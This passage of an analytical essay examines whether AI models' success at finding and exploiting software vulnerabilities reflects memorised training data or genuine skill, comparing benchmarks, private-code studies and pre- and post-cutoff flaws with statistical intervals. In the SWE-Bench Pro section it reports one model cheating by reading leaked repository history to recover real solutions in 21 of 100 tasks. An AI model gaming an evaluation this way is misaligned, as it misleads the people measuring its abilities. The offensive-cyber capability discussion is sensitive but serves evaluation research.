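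One reply is that famous programs are also unusually hard targets, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues chose them. A model might succeed more often on an obscure program, even without the advantage of familiarity, because more of the easy flaws remain. This is a serious point for owners of private software, who care about whether an attack would work. But it doesn't show that familiarity is useless, because famous and obscure programs differ both in difficulty and in how much of them the model saw in training.

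Comparisons between successive models on the same software are better evidence. The table combines figures from Carlini and colleagues, Bot Mutiny and noze. OSS-Fuzz is a collection of continuously fuzzed open-source projects, and ExploitGym is a benchmark that includes flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary applications.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 |
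| OSS-Fuzz targets where the model gained full control of execution | Claude Opus 4.6: 0 | Mythos Preview: 10 |
| Linux kernel flaws exploited with the same system | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | GLM-5.2: 29 | GLM-5.3: 105 |

Firefox and Linux were already famous when the companies trained the earlier models, so the training data presumably included a great deal of both. That exposure alone was clearly not enough for the models to succeed. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, but it did so for both models.

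The two GLM models offer the cleanest comparison because they share a pretraining corpus. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and GLM-5.3 still solved more than three times as many tasks. However, baeke.info reports that Z.ai added data on vulnerability discovery to the training, so the gain may reflect cyber training and not a general improvement in reasoning.

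All four rows of the table are consistent with the exposure view. Familiarity with a program might be necessary but not sufficient, and a more capable model might make better use of what it remembers. Anthropic may already have most of what it needs to test this. It regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, some presumably much better known than others, and it could count how often each project appears in its training data.

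### Closed and little-known software

Mythos Preview found some flaws in programs whose source code is not public. Carlini and colleagues had the model reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program, then search both together, entirely offline. They report flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of a smartphone.

The flaws Anthropic reported in major closed-source operating systems and browsers are the most relevant public evidence, because the source code was probably absent from the training data. They still fall short of a test on unfamiliar software, because people have written a great deal about these products, which often include open-source components that a model could have seen. Vendors had not patched any of the flaws in April 2026, so Anthropic gave no technical details, and outsiders could not tell whether the flaws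 were in proprietary code or in open-source components.

The evidence for less famous software is mostly anecdotal. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 sites use. Finding, testing and reporting the flaw took six hours. An outside security company confirmed it within a day, and it received a CVE number.

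WPIDE is far less famous than Linux, and a model is unlikely to have read much about it. But its code is public, so it may well have been in the training data. WordPress is also one of the most documented systems on the web, and the flaw was of a well-known type. The case fits the variant argument but doesn't rule out exposure. It is also a single success, published because it worked, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

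Otto's choice of target suggests why better anecdotes are scarce. He avoided Linux because thousands of experts already study it, and he avoided neglected programs with few users because a flaw in one would matter to almost nobody. Companies have similar reasons to concentrate on widely used software, because fixing it protects the most people and attracts the most attention. The public record would therefore lean towards famous programs even if models were just as good at attacking obscure ones.

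## Whether models do worse on code they cannot have seen

Some companies have never published their source code or any record of its flaws. A model tested on such software has only two of the four layers of exposure, similar code and general security writing. If models did as well on private programs as on comparable public ones, familiarity with a particular program would matter little, but comparable public programs are hard to find.

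### One private product and 100 public projects

Dozono and colleagues tested five models on 100 flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a closed-source product that monitors software quality. CQSE, a German company that employs two of the researchers, has developed Teamscale for more than ten years. The product contains over 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. CQSE logs security bugs in an internal tracker and doesn't publish them as CVEs.

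The public flaws came from CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark with one flaw per project. The projects range from 511 to 7.7 million lines of code. Every flaw has a public CVE and a public fix, so the models could have had all four layers of exposure.

For each flaw, the researchers put the full pre-repair text of every file that the repair changed into a single prompt. The model had to list any vulnerabilities and name the methods (Java's version of functions) involved. It could not run the program or open other files. A flaw counted as found if the model named at least one method that the developers had changed to fix it. This rule is lenient because a fix may change several methods. A reported vulnerability that included none of those methods counted as a false alarm, even if it was a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

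Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, found 14 of the 35 Teamscale flaws (a recall of 0.40). Its precision was 0.22, which implies about 50 false alarms, or 1.4 per flaw. On the public projects, it found 75 of 100 flaws and raised about 0.9 false alarms per flaw.

| Model | Precision, public | Precision, Teamscale | Recall, public | Recall, Teamscale | F1, public | F1, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
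| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Every score fell for every model. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, average recall from 67% to 45%, and average F1 by a little over 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no significant drop on any measure.

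Even if exposure caused the whole drop, the models kept about two-thirds of their recall on code they had never seen. Some of those successes may be luck, since the prompt contained only files that the fix had changed. But GPT-4o found 20 of the 35 flaws, which would be hard to explain if it relied mainly on remembering particular programs.

The researchers also sorted the flaws into two broad types. Access-control flaws let someone reach things they should not be able to reach, and injection flaws let an attacker's input run as code or commands. The public set has 46 access-control flaws and 54 injection flaws, and the Teamscale set has 25 access-control flaws and 10 injection flaws.

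| Model | Access control F1, public | Access control F1, Teamscale | Injection F1, public | Injection F1, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Average F1 fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection, but GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws than on the public ones. With only ten injection flaws, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by ten points.

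### How much of the drop could be chance

An approximate 95% interval shows how far sampling luck could have moved a result. If a model finds a share p₁ of n₁ public flaws and a share p₂ of n₂ private ones, the interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall fell from 75 in 100 to 14 in 35, a difference of 0.35:

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.00188 + 0.00686) = 0.35 ± 0.18

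The data are therefore compatible with a drop of anywhere from 17 to 53 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found 74 in 100 and 20 in 35, the calculation is

0.169 ± 1.96 × √(0.00192 + 0.00700) = 0.169 ± 0.185

This interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a drop of 35. It includes zero, so the recall figures alone don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on Teamscale.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small private set, which contributes nearly four times as much variance as the public one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had found the same share of 100 Teamscale flaws, the interval would have run from about 4 to 30 points and excluded zero.

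All the models faced the same 35 flaws, so if those flaws happen to be hard, every score will fall. The five falling scores are therefore not five independent confirmations. The formula also treats the flaws as independent, although a single team wrote all the code that contains them. At best, the interval describes flaws like Teamscale's, and it gives little indication of how much scores would vary from one private product to another.

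### Other explanations for the drop

Teamscale may simply contain harder flaws. Its developers review code and use static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the program. These checks probably remove many easy flaws before anyone logs them as security bugs. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws could be unusually complex, or that a code analysis tool could be especially difficult for language models. They present their work as a case study of one product and do not claim that it represents commercial software.

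The different mix of access-control and injection flaws can't explain the drop on its own. All five models had higher recall on access control than on injection in the public set, and Teamscale has proportionally more access-control flaws. Reweighting the public results to match Teamscale's mix raises average recall from 67% to 69.5%, which widens the gap from about 22 points to about 24.

However, the two types are too broad to make the sets comparable. All 46 access-control flaws in the public set are of one well-known kind, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder the program is supposed to use. The researchers lacked precise labels for Teamscale's flaws, so its 25 access-control flaws may include other kinds, such as a missing check on which users may see a project. A model can recognize the first kind in almost any program, but it may need to know the product's own rules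 to notice that such a check is missing.

The set-up may have made exposure matter more than it would for an agent that could open any file in the codebase. The prompt left out every file that the fix hadn't changed, and some of those files may have been necessary for understanding the flaw. A model might have recalled the missing code from a public project, but it could not do so for Teamscale. However, the researchers gave the models the right files, so the test left out the search through a large codebase, where familiarity might help most.

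The five models are also old. Their latest knowledge cutoff was October 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Repeating the test with current agents would be more informative than analyzing these results further. CQSE keeps the Teamscale flaws off the internet to keep them out of future training data, but it offers the set to individual research groups.

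If the drop does come from exposure, the models may have been familiar with the public projects' code, recalled their CVEs and fixes, or both. The researchers tried to separate old flaws from new ones by CVE date, but the results were inconclusive. The models only had to locate flaws, so the comparison doesn't show whether exposure helps them build exploits.

Earlier work on ordinary coding tasks also found mixed results. In a 2024 study cited by Dozono and colleagues, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues compared how well models completed and summarized open and closed code. The models did significantly worse on closed code in C++, but there was no significant difference in C#.

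### Private repositories in ordinary programming

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger comparison, using programming tasks that aren't specific to security. Deng, Da and colleagues drew 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that their company, Scale AI, had acquired from startups, and 731 from 11 public projects. The tasks take much the same form as SWE-Bench's. The real solutions average 107 lines across about four files, so the tasks require much more than naming a faulty method.

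In the first results, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 41.8% and 15.7%. But the public and private runs may not have had the same limits. According to Morph, a company that sells coding tools and tracks the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale capped the cost of some public runs and stopped them after 50 turns, while others had 250 turns and no cost cap.

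Scale Labs gives GPT-5 a public score of 23.3%. If that is the right figure to compare with its private score, GPT-5 lost about 8 points rather than 26. The same page shows Claude Opus 4.1 falling about 5 points, from 22.7% to 17.8%.

Newer models show gaps too. Morph copied the following scores from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval, calculated by combining Scale's margins of error for each pair of scores.

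| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Drop, in points | Interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 4 to 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 9 to 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | −2 to 12 |

The comparison for Opus 4.6 is the least reliable, because Scale ran its public and private tests with different agent software. The other three models used mini-swe-agent on both sets. Morph reports that some of mini-swe-agent's task environments included the project's later history, where an agent could find the real solution. In one trial, Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The program's maintainers fixed the problem in March 2026, but Scale has not said which version produced which score. If this kind of cheating was more common on the public tasks,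 it would have made the drops look larger.

Even a fair pair of scores would be hard to interpret, because the public tasks are a poor example of familiar code. Deng and colleagues chose projects under copyleft licences because they thought AI companies would be wary of training on them for legal reasons. If they were right, the models may have seen little of either set, and the drop would mostly reflect the startups' code being harder to work with. The researchers mention that company codebases are difficult to navigate. But copyleft code is easy to find on the web, so the models may well have trained on it anyway.

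Scale has another 858 tasks from 12 other public projects, which it keeps secret so that it can check whether models have overfitted to the published tasks. Comparing results on these tasks with results on the startup tasks could help, because neither set is published. This would remove the advantage that models or their developers may have seen the exact tasks in the public set. Exposure to the code would then be one of the main remaining differences, though the codebases could still differ in difficulty.

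Models may do better on more familiar code even when all of it is public. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents a continuously updated set of programming tasks, some from the well-known projects used in the original SWE-bench and 1,103 from other projects. The best agent solved 22.96% of the tasks from the well-known projects and 18.89% of the others. The difference is modest, but the other projects were generally smaller, which would suggest a difference in the opposite direction. It might come from exposure in pretraining, or from developers having tuned their agents on the original benchmark.

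### Attacks on networks built from scratch

A security tester can also create a target that has never existed. The security company Irregular did this in *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of simulated attacks on organizations. Irregular says its designers study real incidents to work out the attackers' decisions and the conditions they faced, then build new networks around similar problems. The networks contain websites, internal documents, monitoring tools and simulated employees. An agent has to plan and carry out a series of steps that depend on one another, and recover when one fails.

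Irregular does not base the scenarios on published security contests and keeps them private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on nine of the scenarios, with each model's success rate averaged across the nine:

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.0% |

OpenAI's models have since scored higher. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% on ten scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. The scenarios differ from Anthropic's nine, so the two companies' scores are only roughly comparable. Both sets are also small. With nine scenarios, going from never solving one to always solving it raises the average by 11 points.

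The stronger models complete many of the scenarios even though no published solution exists for them. This is good evidence that agents do not succeed at attacks only by repeating solutions they have read.

Irregular's tests are weaker evidence about unfamiliar software, because they use realistic operating systems, applications and services, including legacy systems, that a model may know very well. An agent could be seeing a network for the first time but recognize nearly every program on it. If one of those programs is out of date, the training data may have included a CVE for the flaw the agent needs. Much of the difficulty also lies in coordinating the attack, which is a different skill from finding a new flaw in source code.

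### Why a private score needs a public one beside it

A score on private material shows what a model can do without exposure to that material, but not how much exposure would have helped. Suppose a company has a private library similar to Fernpack, and an agent exploits it in 40 of 100 attempts. If the agent also succeeds 40 times against Fernpack, exposure may make no difference. If it succeeds 80 times, exposure may have doubled its success.

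The same goes for Mythos 5's 47.0% on CyScenarioBench. Its scores on public benchmarks aren't comparable to it, because the tasks differ. In ExploitGym, for example, the model is given a known flaw and an input that triggers it and has to write an exploit, whereas in CyScenarioBench it has to carry out a whole operation.

Having both scores is only a start, because

difference in scores = effect of exposure + effect of any difference in difficulty

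Fernpack might be easier to attack than the private library for reasons unrelated to training. Dozono and colleagues have scores for both, but can't separate the effect of training from a difference in difficulty. Matching the programs by language, size, purpose and type of flaw would help. So would having human experts who know neither program attempt both sets. If they found the private flaws as easy as the public ones, a drop in the model's score on the private ones would be much stronger evidence of exposure. Kandpal and colleagues made a similar check with people in their study of trivia.

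In the most convincing design, researchers would publish a random half of a collection of private programs, wait until a later model had trained on it, and compare the model's scores on the two halves. Random selection would make the halves similar in difficulty on average. However, the owners would have to give up the secrecy of the published code, and the researchers would need to confirm that it had entered the training corpus.

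### Programs available only in compiled form

Companies usually distribute closed-source programs in compiled form, as processor instructions without the source code that programmers wrote. Compiling removes the comments and often most of the names. An agent that attacks such a program has to reverse-engineer it, which means working out what it does from the compiled code. The closed-source flaws that Carlini and colleagues reported show that Mythos Preview could do this.

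More recent evidence comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which agents attack real, current software and hardware. Irregular sets a goal for each challenge but plants no flaw, and some challenges may require a zero-day. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered parts of the system on an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

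Irregular does not say whether those parts of the phone's system were closed source or report separate success rates for open-source and closed-source targets. Another case study involves an open-source database. The 86 successes show growing skill against real products, many of them probably well documented, but they don't show how much harder closed-source targets are.

By default, Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic says this is because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. It kept the same rule for Claude Fable 5.1. The rule is evidence that Anthropic is concerned about attacks on compiled programs, but it doesn't measure how capable the models are of carrying them out. Because of the rule, outside researchers may need special access to measure that.

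A fair test would have to separate the effect of unfamiliar code from the difficulty of working without source code. If an agent did worse on a compiled closed-source program than on Fernpack with its source available, either could be the reason. Researchers could instead give the agent only a compiled copy of Fernpack and compare the results with those on closed-source programs of similar size and purpose. They could then provide Fernpack's source as well, to see how much of the difficulty came from the compiled form. Even with only the compiled copy, the agent might recognize Fernpack and remember its source, which would be part of the advantage being measured.

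## Whether scores fall for flaws disclosed after the cutoff

Nobody reported the flaw in Fernpack until 2021, so a model with training data up to 2023 could probably have learned about it from that data, but a model whose data ended in 2020 could not have. Researchers can therefore test for memorization without any private code by checking whether a model scores lower on flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff than on those disclosed before it.

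If a flaw was disclosed after the cutoff, only the record of the flaw is missing from the training data. The other three layers of exposure, including the faulty code itself, may still be there. A lower score on later flaws would therefore suggest that the model had been recalling CVE entries, patches or write-ups for earlier ones. A steady score would be evidence against that kind of recall, but it would provide little evidence about whether familiarity with a codebase helps.

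### Why the dates can mislead

Faulty code is often much older than its disclosure. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found by fuzzing 188 open-source projects, mostly written in C or C++. The paper cites an earlier study in which fuzzing took a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw in such projects. By coincidence, the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from 324 days after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, one of the models tested. If these flaws are typical, at least half of those dated after GPT-4.1's cutoff were already in the code by then.

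Information about a flaw comes out gradually. Dozono and colleagues point out that a CVE entry usually appears after the fix and other details are public, so a model may have trained on the patch for a flaw whose CVE is dated after the model's cutoff. And a flaw disclosed a month before the cutoff may have had little written about it by then. Both problems make the flaws dated before and after the cutoff more alike in exposure, so comparing them could miss a real effect.

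Difficulty can also change over time. Fuzzers and reviewers tend to catch the easy flaws in a mature project first, so later ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to training. Difficulty could also fall. Dozono and colleagues suggest that AI assistants may have written much of the code produced since 2023, which would make it resemble the code models were trained on.

The later group is also usually small, because little time passes between a model's cutoff and the test. Suppose a model solves a share p₁ of the earlier flaws and its true success rate on later ones is p₂. If the earlier group is very large, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many later flaws:

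n ≈ 7.84 × p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a drop. n is about 150 if a weak model's score halves from 10% to 5%, but only about 18 if a strong model's score halves from 60% to 30%.

Researchers can partly correct for changing difficulty by giving the same flaws to two models with different cutoffs. Harder flaws should lower both scores, but missing records should lower only the score of the model with the earlier cutoff. So

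effect of missing records ≈ fall for the earlier-cutoff model − fall for the later-cutoff model

This works only if harder flaws would cost both models about the same number of points.

### Java flaws from before and after 2023

Dozono and colleagues, whose main result was a drop on one company's private code, also split their 100 public Java flaws by CVE year, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. However, none of the five models had a cutoff earlier than October 2023, and only one of the 19 later CVEs dates from 2024. For the two Claude models, at least 18 of the 19 later flaws came before the cutoff. The split therefore compares older flaws with newer ones, which had been public for less time when the training data ended.

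| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Found, CVE before 2023 | Found, CVE from 2023 | Change in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 65 of 81 | 11 of 19 | −22 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 59 of 81 | 9 of 19 | −25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 34 of 81 | 8 of 19 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 63 of 81 | 12 of 19 | −15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 61 of 81 | 13 of 19 | −7 |

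Only three of the 15 tests (five models on three measures) showed a statistically significant drop, in recall for GPT-4o and in recall and F1 for o3-mini.

Because the models' cutoffs differ by up to a year, the table also allows a rough version of the two-model comparison. Excluding Gemini, recall fell most for the models with the earliest cutoffs and least for the model with the latest, as expected if exposure helps. But Gemini's recall didn't fall at all, even though its cutoff is only a month after GPT-4o's. The counts are also so small that if GPT-4o had found four more of the 19 newer flaws, its recall would hardly have fallen.

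### Judging code and written reports

In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to judge whether C and C++ code contains a flaw. To check that its improvement didn't come from leaked answers, they collected 31 flaws whose patches were newer than the knowledge cutoffs of all the models they compared. They tested each model on both the faulty and the repaired code for each flaw. A model succeeded only if it identified the flaw in the faulty code and recognized that the repaired code no longer had it.

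On flaws disclosed after the cutoff, the models ranked in much the same order as on the main test. Li and colleagues' small model still beat some far larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, and remained competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1. This suggests that its advantage over its rivals didn't come from having seen the answers. The ranking doesn't show whether exposure raised all the models' scores, because it would stay the same if every model lost half its points. Comparing absolute scores wouldn't show this either, because the recent set included only flaws that developers had fixed by changing a single function.

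*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, found higher scores on later flaws. The study gave three inexpensive models written reports on 384 flaws, half from before August 2023 and half from November 2023 onward. The models answered four questions that security teams use to decide what to fix first, such as whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. The study used 12 styles of prompt, for a total of 144 combinations of model, prompt and question. The average F1 was 0.393 on the earlier flaws and 0.437 on the later ones.

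The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.075), and the p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 144 scores all come from the same flaws and so aren't independent. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated and conflicting reports in the training data about older flaws misled the models. That is plausible for a question like whether a flaw is under attack, since the answer changes over time. The official answers may also be out of date. In one case the official answer was that no exploitation was known, although a public database already listed an exploit.

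This finding has little bearing on exploit skill, because the models only classified reports without having to find or use a flaw. It does show that exposure can hurt as well as help. Al Haddad and colleagues also review research on ordinary programming, where the results are mixed. Roberts and colleagues found that two versions of ChatGPT did worse on coding problems published after their cutoffs. Cao and colleagues found that some models were better at completing newer code, and they too suspected that AI had written much of it.

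### Reproducing crashes in CyberGym

CyberGym is the largest cutoff comparison. An agent gets a project's source code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. It has to produce a proof of concept that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The median project has 387,491 lines of code. Wang and colleagues added 139 recent flaws to the benchmark, partly to test for contamination. For the four models with more than 50 flaws disclosed after their cutoffs, they compared results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% interval for the change, calculated from their counts.

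| Model | Cutoff | Earlier flaws reproduced | Later flaws reproduced | Change, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | +0.6 | −6.5 to +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | −4.1 | −8.2 to 0.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | September 2024 | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | +0.2 | −5.0 to +5.4 |
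| o4-mini | June 2024 | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | +0.4 | −2.4 to +3.2 |

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in any model's scores between flaws disclosed before and after the cutoff. They also checked whether the later flaws were harder, using the length of the original crashing input as a rough measure of difficulty, and found the two groups very similar.

The results are good evidence that contamination doesn't account for most of the scores. If the models had succeeded mainly by recalling patches, three of the four probably wouldn't have done slightly better on the later flaws. But the intervals are wide enough that contamination could still have a substantial effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true success rate could be less than half as high on later flaws as on earlier ones. GPT-4.1 solved eight later flaws, but would have solved about 14 at its earlier rate.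 At their earlier rates, the four models together would have had between 36 and 37 successes on later flaws, and they had 32.

CyberGym could also support the two-model comparison, but only 29 of its flaws were disclosed between the cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. At the success rates in the table, each model would have solved two or three of them.

The description in the prompt may also have hidden an effect of exposure. It contains much of what a CVE entry does, including the approximate location and cause of the flaw, so a model that remembered the entry would gain little. In an earlier experiment in 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given the CVE descriptions and 7% without them.

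Memory of a flaw's record should be most useful when the prompt omits the description. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without descriptions, and it reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and five of the 142 disclosed after the cutoff, which is also 3.5%. This is the most relevant comparison in the paper because the model had to locate the flaw itself, but five successes are too few to rule out a large difference.

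The agents also found zero-days, flaws that nobody had recorded. While trying to reproduce known flaws, they sometimes crashed the repaired version of a program, and Wang and colleagues traced some of these crashes to nine zero-days that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The researchers then had two models search the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common, bringing the total to 34.

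GPT-5 used high reasoning effort in this search, and with that setting it also did better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws. That would be surprising if scores on known flaws mostly reflected recall. But familiarity with these open-source projects may have helped with both tasks.

### Smart contracts that attackers robbed after the cutoff

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Thieves exploit them often, and each theft has a public date. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used these dated thefts to build SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code but no description of the flaw. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write an exploit that makes a profit on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

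Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 (51%) of the 405 contracts. Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together exploited 19 (56%) of the 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' cutoffs. Opus 4.5, which had the latest cutoff, exploited 13 (65%) of the 20 that attackers robbed after June 1, 2025.

So the success rate didn't fall, and these scores are high enough that a large fall would have been visible. With 34 contracts, the 95% interval for the later rate runs from about 39% to 73%. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because they pool different numbers of models and the thefts of 2025 may have been easier or harder than earlier ones. Still, the agents probably couldn't have done this well if they depended on accounts of each theft.

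Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination might remain, because attacks on smart contracts are so public. They therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, all launched between April and October 2025. Neither model had a cutoff later than March 2025, so both the contracts and any flaws in them were new. This is a stricter test than CyberGym, where much of the faulty code was probably older than the cutoff.

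Both agents found two previously unknown flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in the simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently exploited one of the flaws. In both cases the developers had left out a routine safeguard. They forgot to mark a function as read-only in one contract and didn't check who was entitled to withdraw fees in the other.

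The experiment shows that agents can exploit a program without having trained on it or on a record of its flaw. It can't show how much such training would help, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts had flaws that the agents missed. The contracts were also partly familiar, because they all followed the same technical standard for tokens and developers often copy contract code.

### Contest challenges

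In capture-the-flag contests, competitors break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret. For *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama collected 28 challenges from 11 contests held between September 2025 and March 2026, after the cutoffs of the two models they tested. Each agent had up to three attempts of 60 minutes. They discarded any run in which the agent broke the rules, for example by looking up a published solution.

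| Stage reached, out of 28 challenges | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a proof of concept | 26 | 26 |
| Learned the memory addresses it needed | 15 | 18 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |
| Solved it when allowed twice the time | 16 | 23 |

The agents had no trouble finding flaws in challenges that were almost certainly absent from their training data. Most of the failures came later, when the agents had to work out where a program's data was in memory. An exploit often depends on those addresses, and memorization could hardly have helped find them because the operating system picks them at random each time the program runs.

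The agents did better with more time and with information from their own failures. When Fujiwara and colleagues gave the agents the logs of their earlier attempts at eight of the hardest challenges, success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. This suggests the agents could work out part of what they lacked by trying, as one would expect if exploiting new programs depends on reasoning and feedback.

The study had no comparison group of older challenges, so the agents might have done even better on contests from before their cutoffs. Contest programs are also much smaller than most commercial software, and their flaws are put there for people to find. Fujiwara and colleagues warn that finding flaws could become the obstacle in larger programs. The near-perfect discovery rate is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would search a million lines of unfamiliar code.

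### How benchmarks age

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 11.9%, in the first CyberGym results, published in June 2025. The 2026 version of the paper reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 22.0% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort on a random subset of 300 flaws. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its tests of Claude Opus 5 because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum.

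All 1,507 flaws in CyberGym were disclosed more than a year before Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026, so there are no later flaws to compare them with. The model's training data may also have included the benchmark, since Wang and colleagues put the tasks and code online.

Other tests have become outdated in the same way. The thefts in SCONE-bench all took place by the end of 2025, and the last of the 28 contest challenges dates from March 2026, so both sets predate Opus 5's cutoff. Epoch AI notes that the V8 flaws in ExploitBench date from 2024 or later, so Opus 5 may have trained on records of many of them. The same goes for the Firefox flaws that Carlini and colleagues used in tests they described in April 2026. Tasks that tested one model fairly can therefore be contaminated for its successor.

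Two results suggest that much of the improvement on these benchmarks is real. On the same 300 CyberGym flaws, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. The training data was the same in both cases, so a difference in exposure can't explain the gap, although longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers. On SCONE-bench, the share of post-cutoff contracts that agents exploited rose from 2% to 56% in one year.

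Neither result covers the later rise to saturation on CyberGym, when newer models could have trained on all of its flaws. How much contamination contributed to that rise is unknown. A cutoff comparison also stops working near the maximum score, because a model that solves almost everything will do about equally well on flaws disclosed before and after the cutoff, even if it recalls some answers and works out others.

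Adding new flaws continuously would help, but each is useful only until a model with a later cutoff is released. The 139 recent flaws in CyberGym span almost nine months, so about 16 a month passed the researchers' quality checks. At that rate, a collection would have gained 30 to 45 flaws between Opus 5's cutoff and the publication of Anthropic's tests two to three months later. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require almost 200.

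## What happens when familiar code is changed

Suppose an agent can exploit Fernpack only because it remembers the code or an account of the 2021 flaw. Renaming every function in Fernpack should then lower the agent's success rate, even though the program would behave the same. An agent that works by reading and running the code should do about as well with the new names. Researchers can run this test on old public software, so they don't need private code or flaws disclosed after the training cutoff.

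They can also do the reverse, by leaving a famous program almost as it is and planting a new flaw in it. The agent may then know the program well, but it can't have read about the flaw. The two designs affect different layers of exposure:

| Layer of exposure | Old flaw, new names | New flaw, familiar program |
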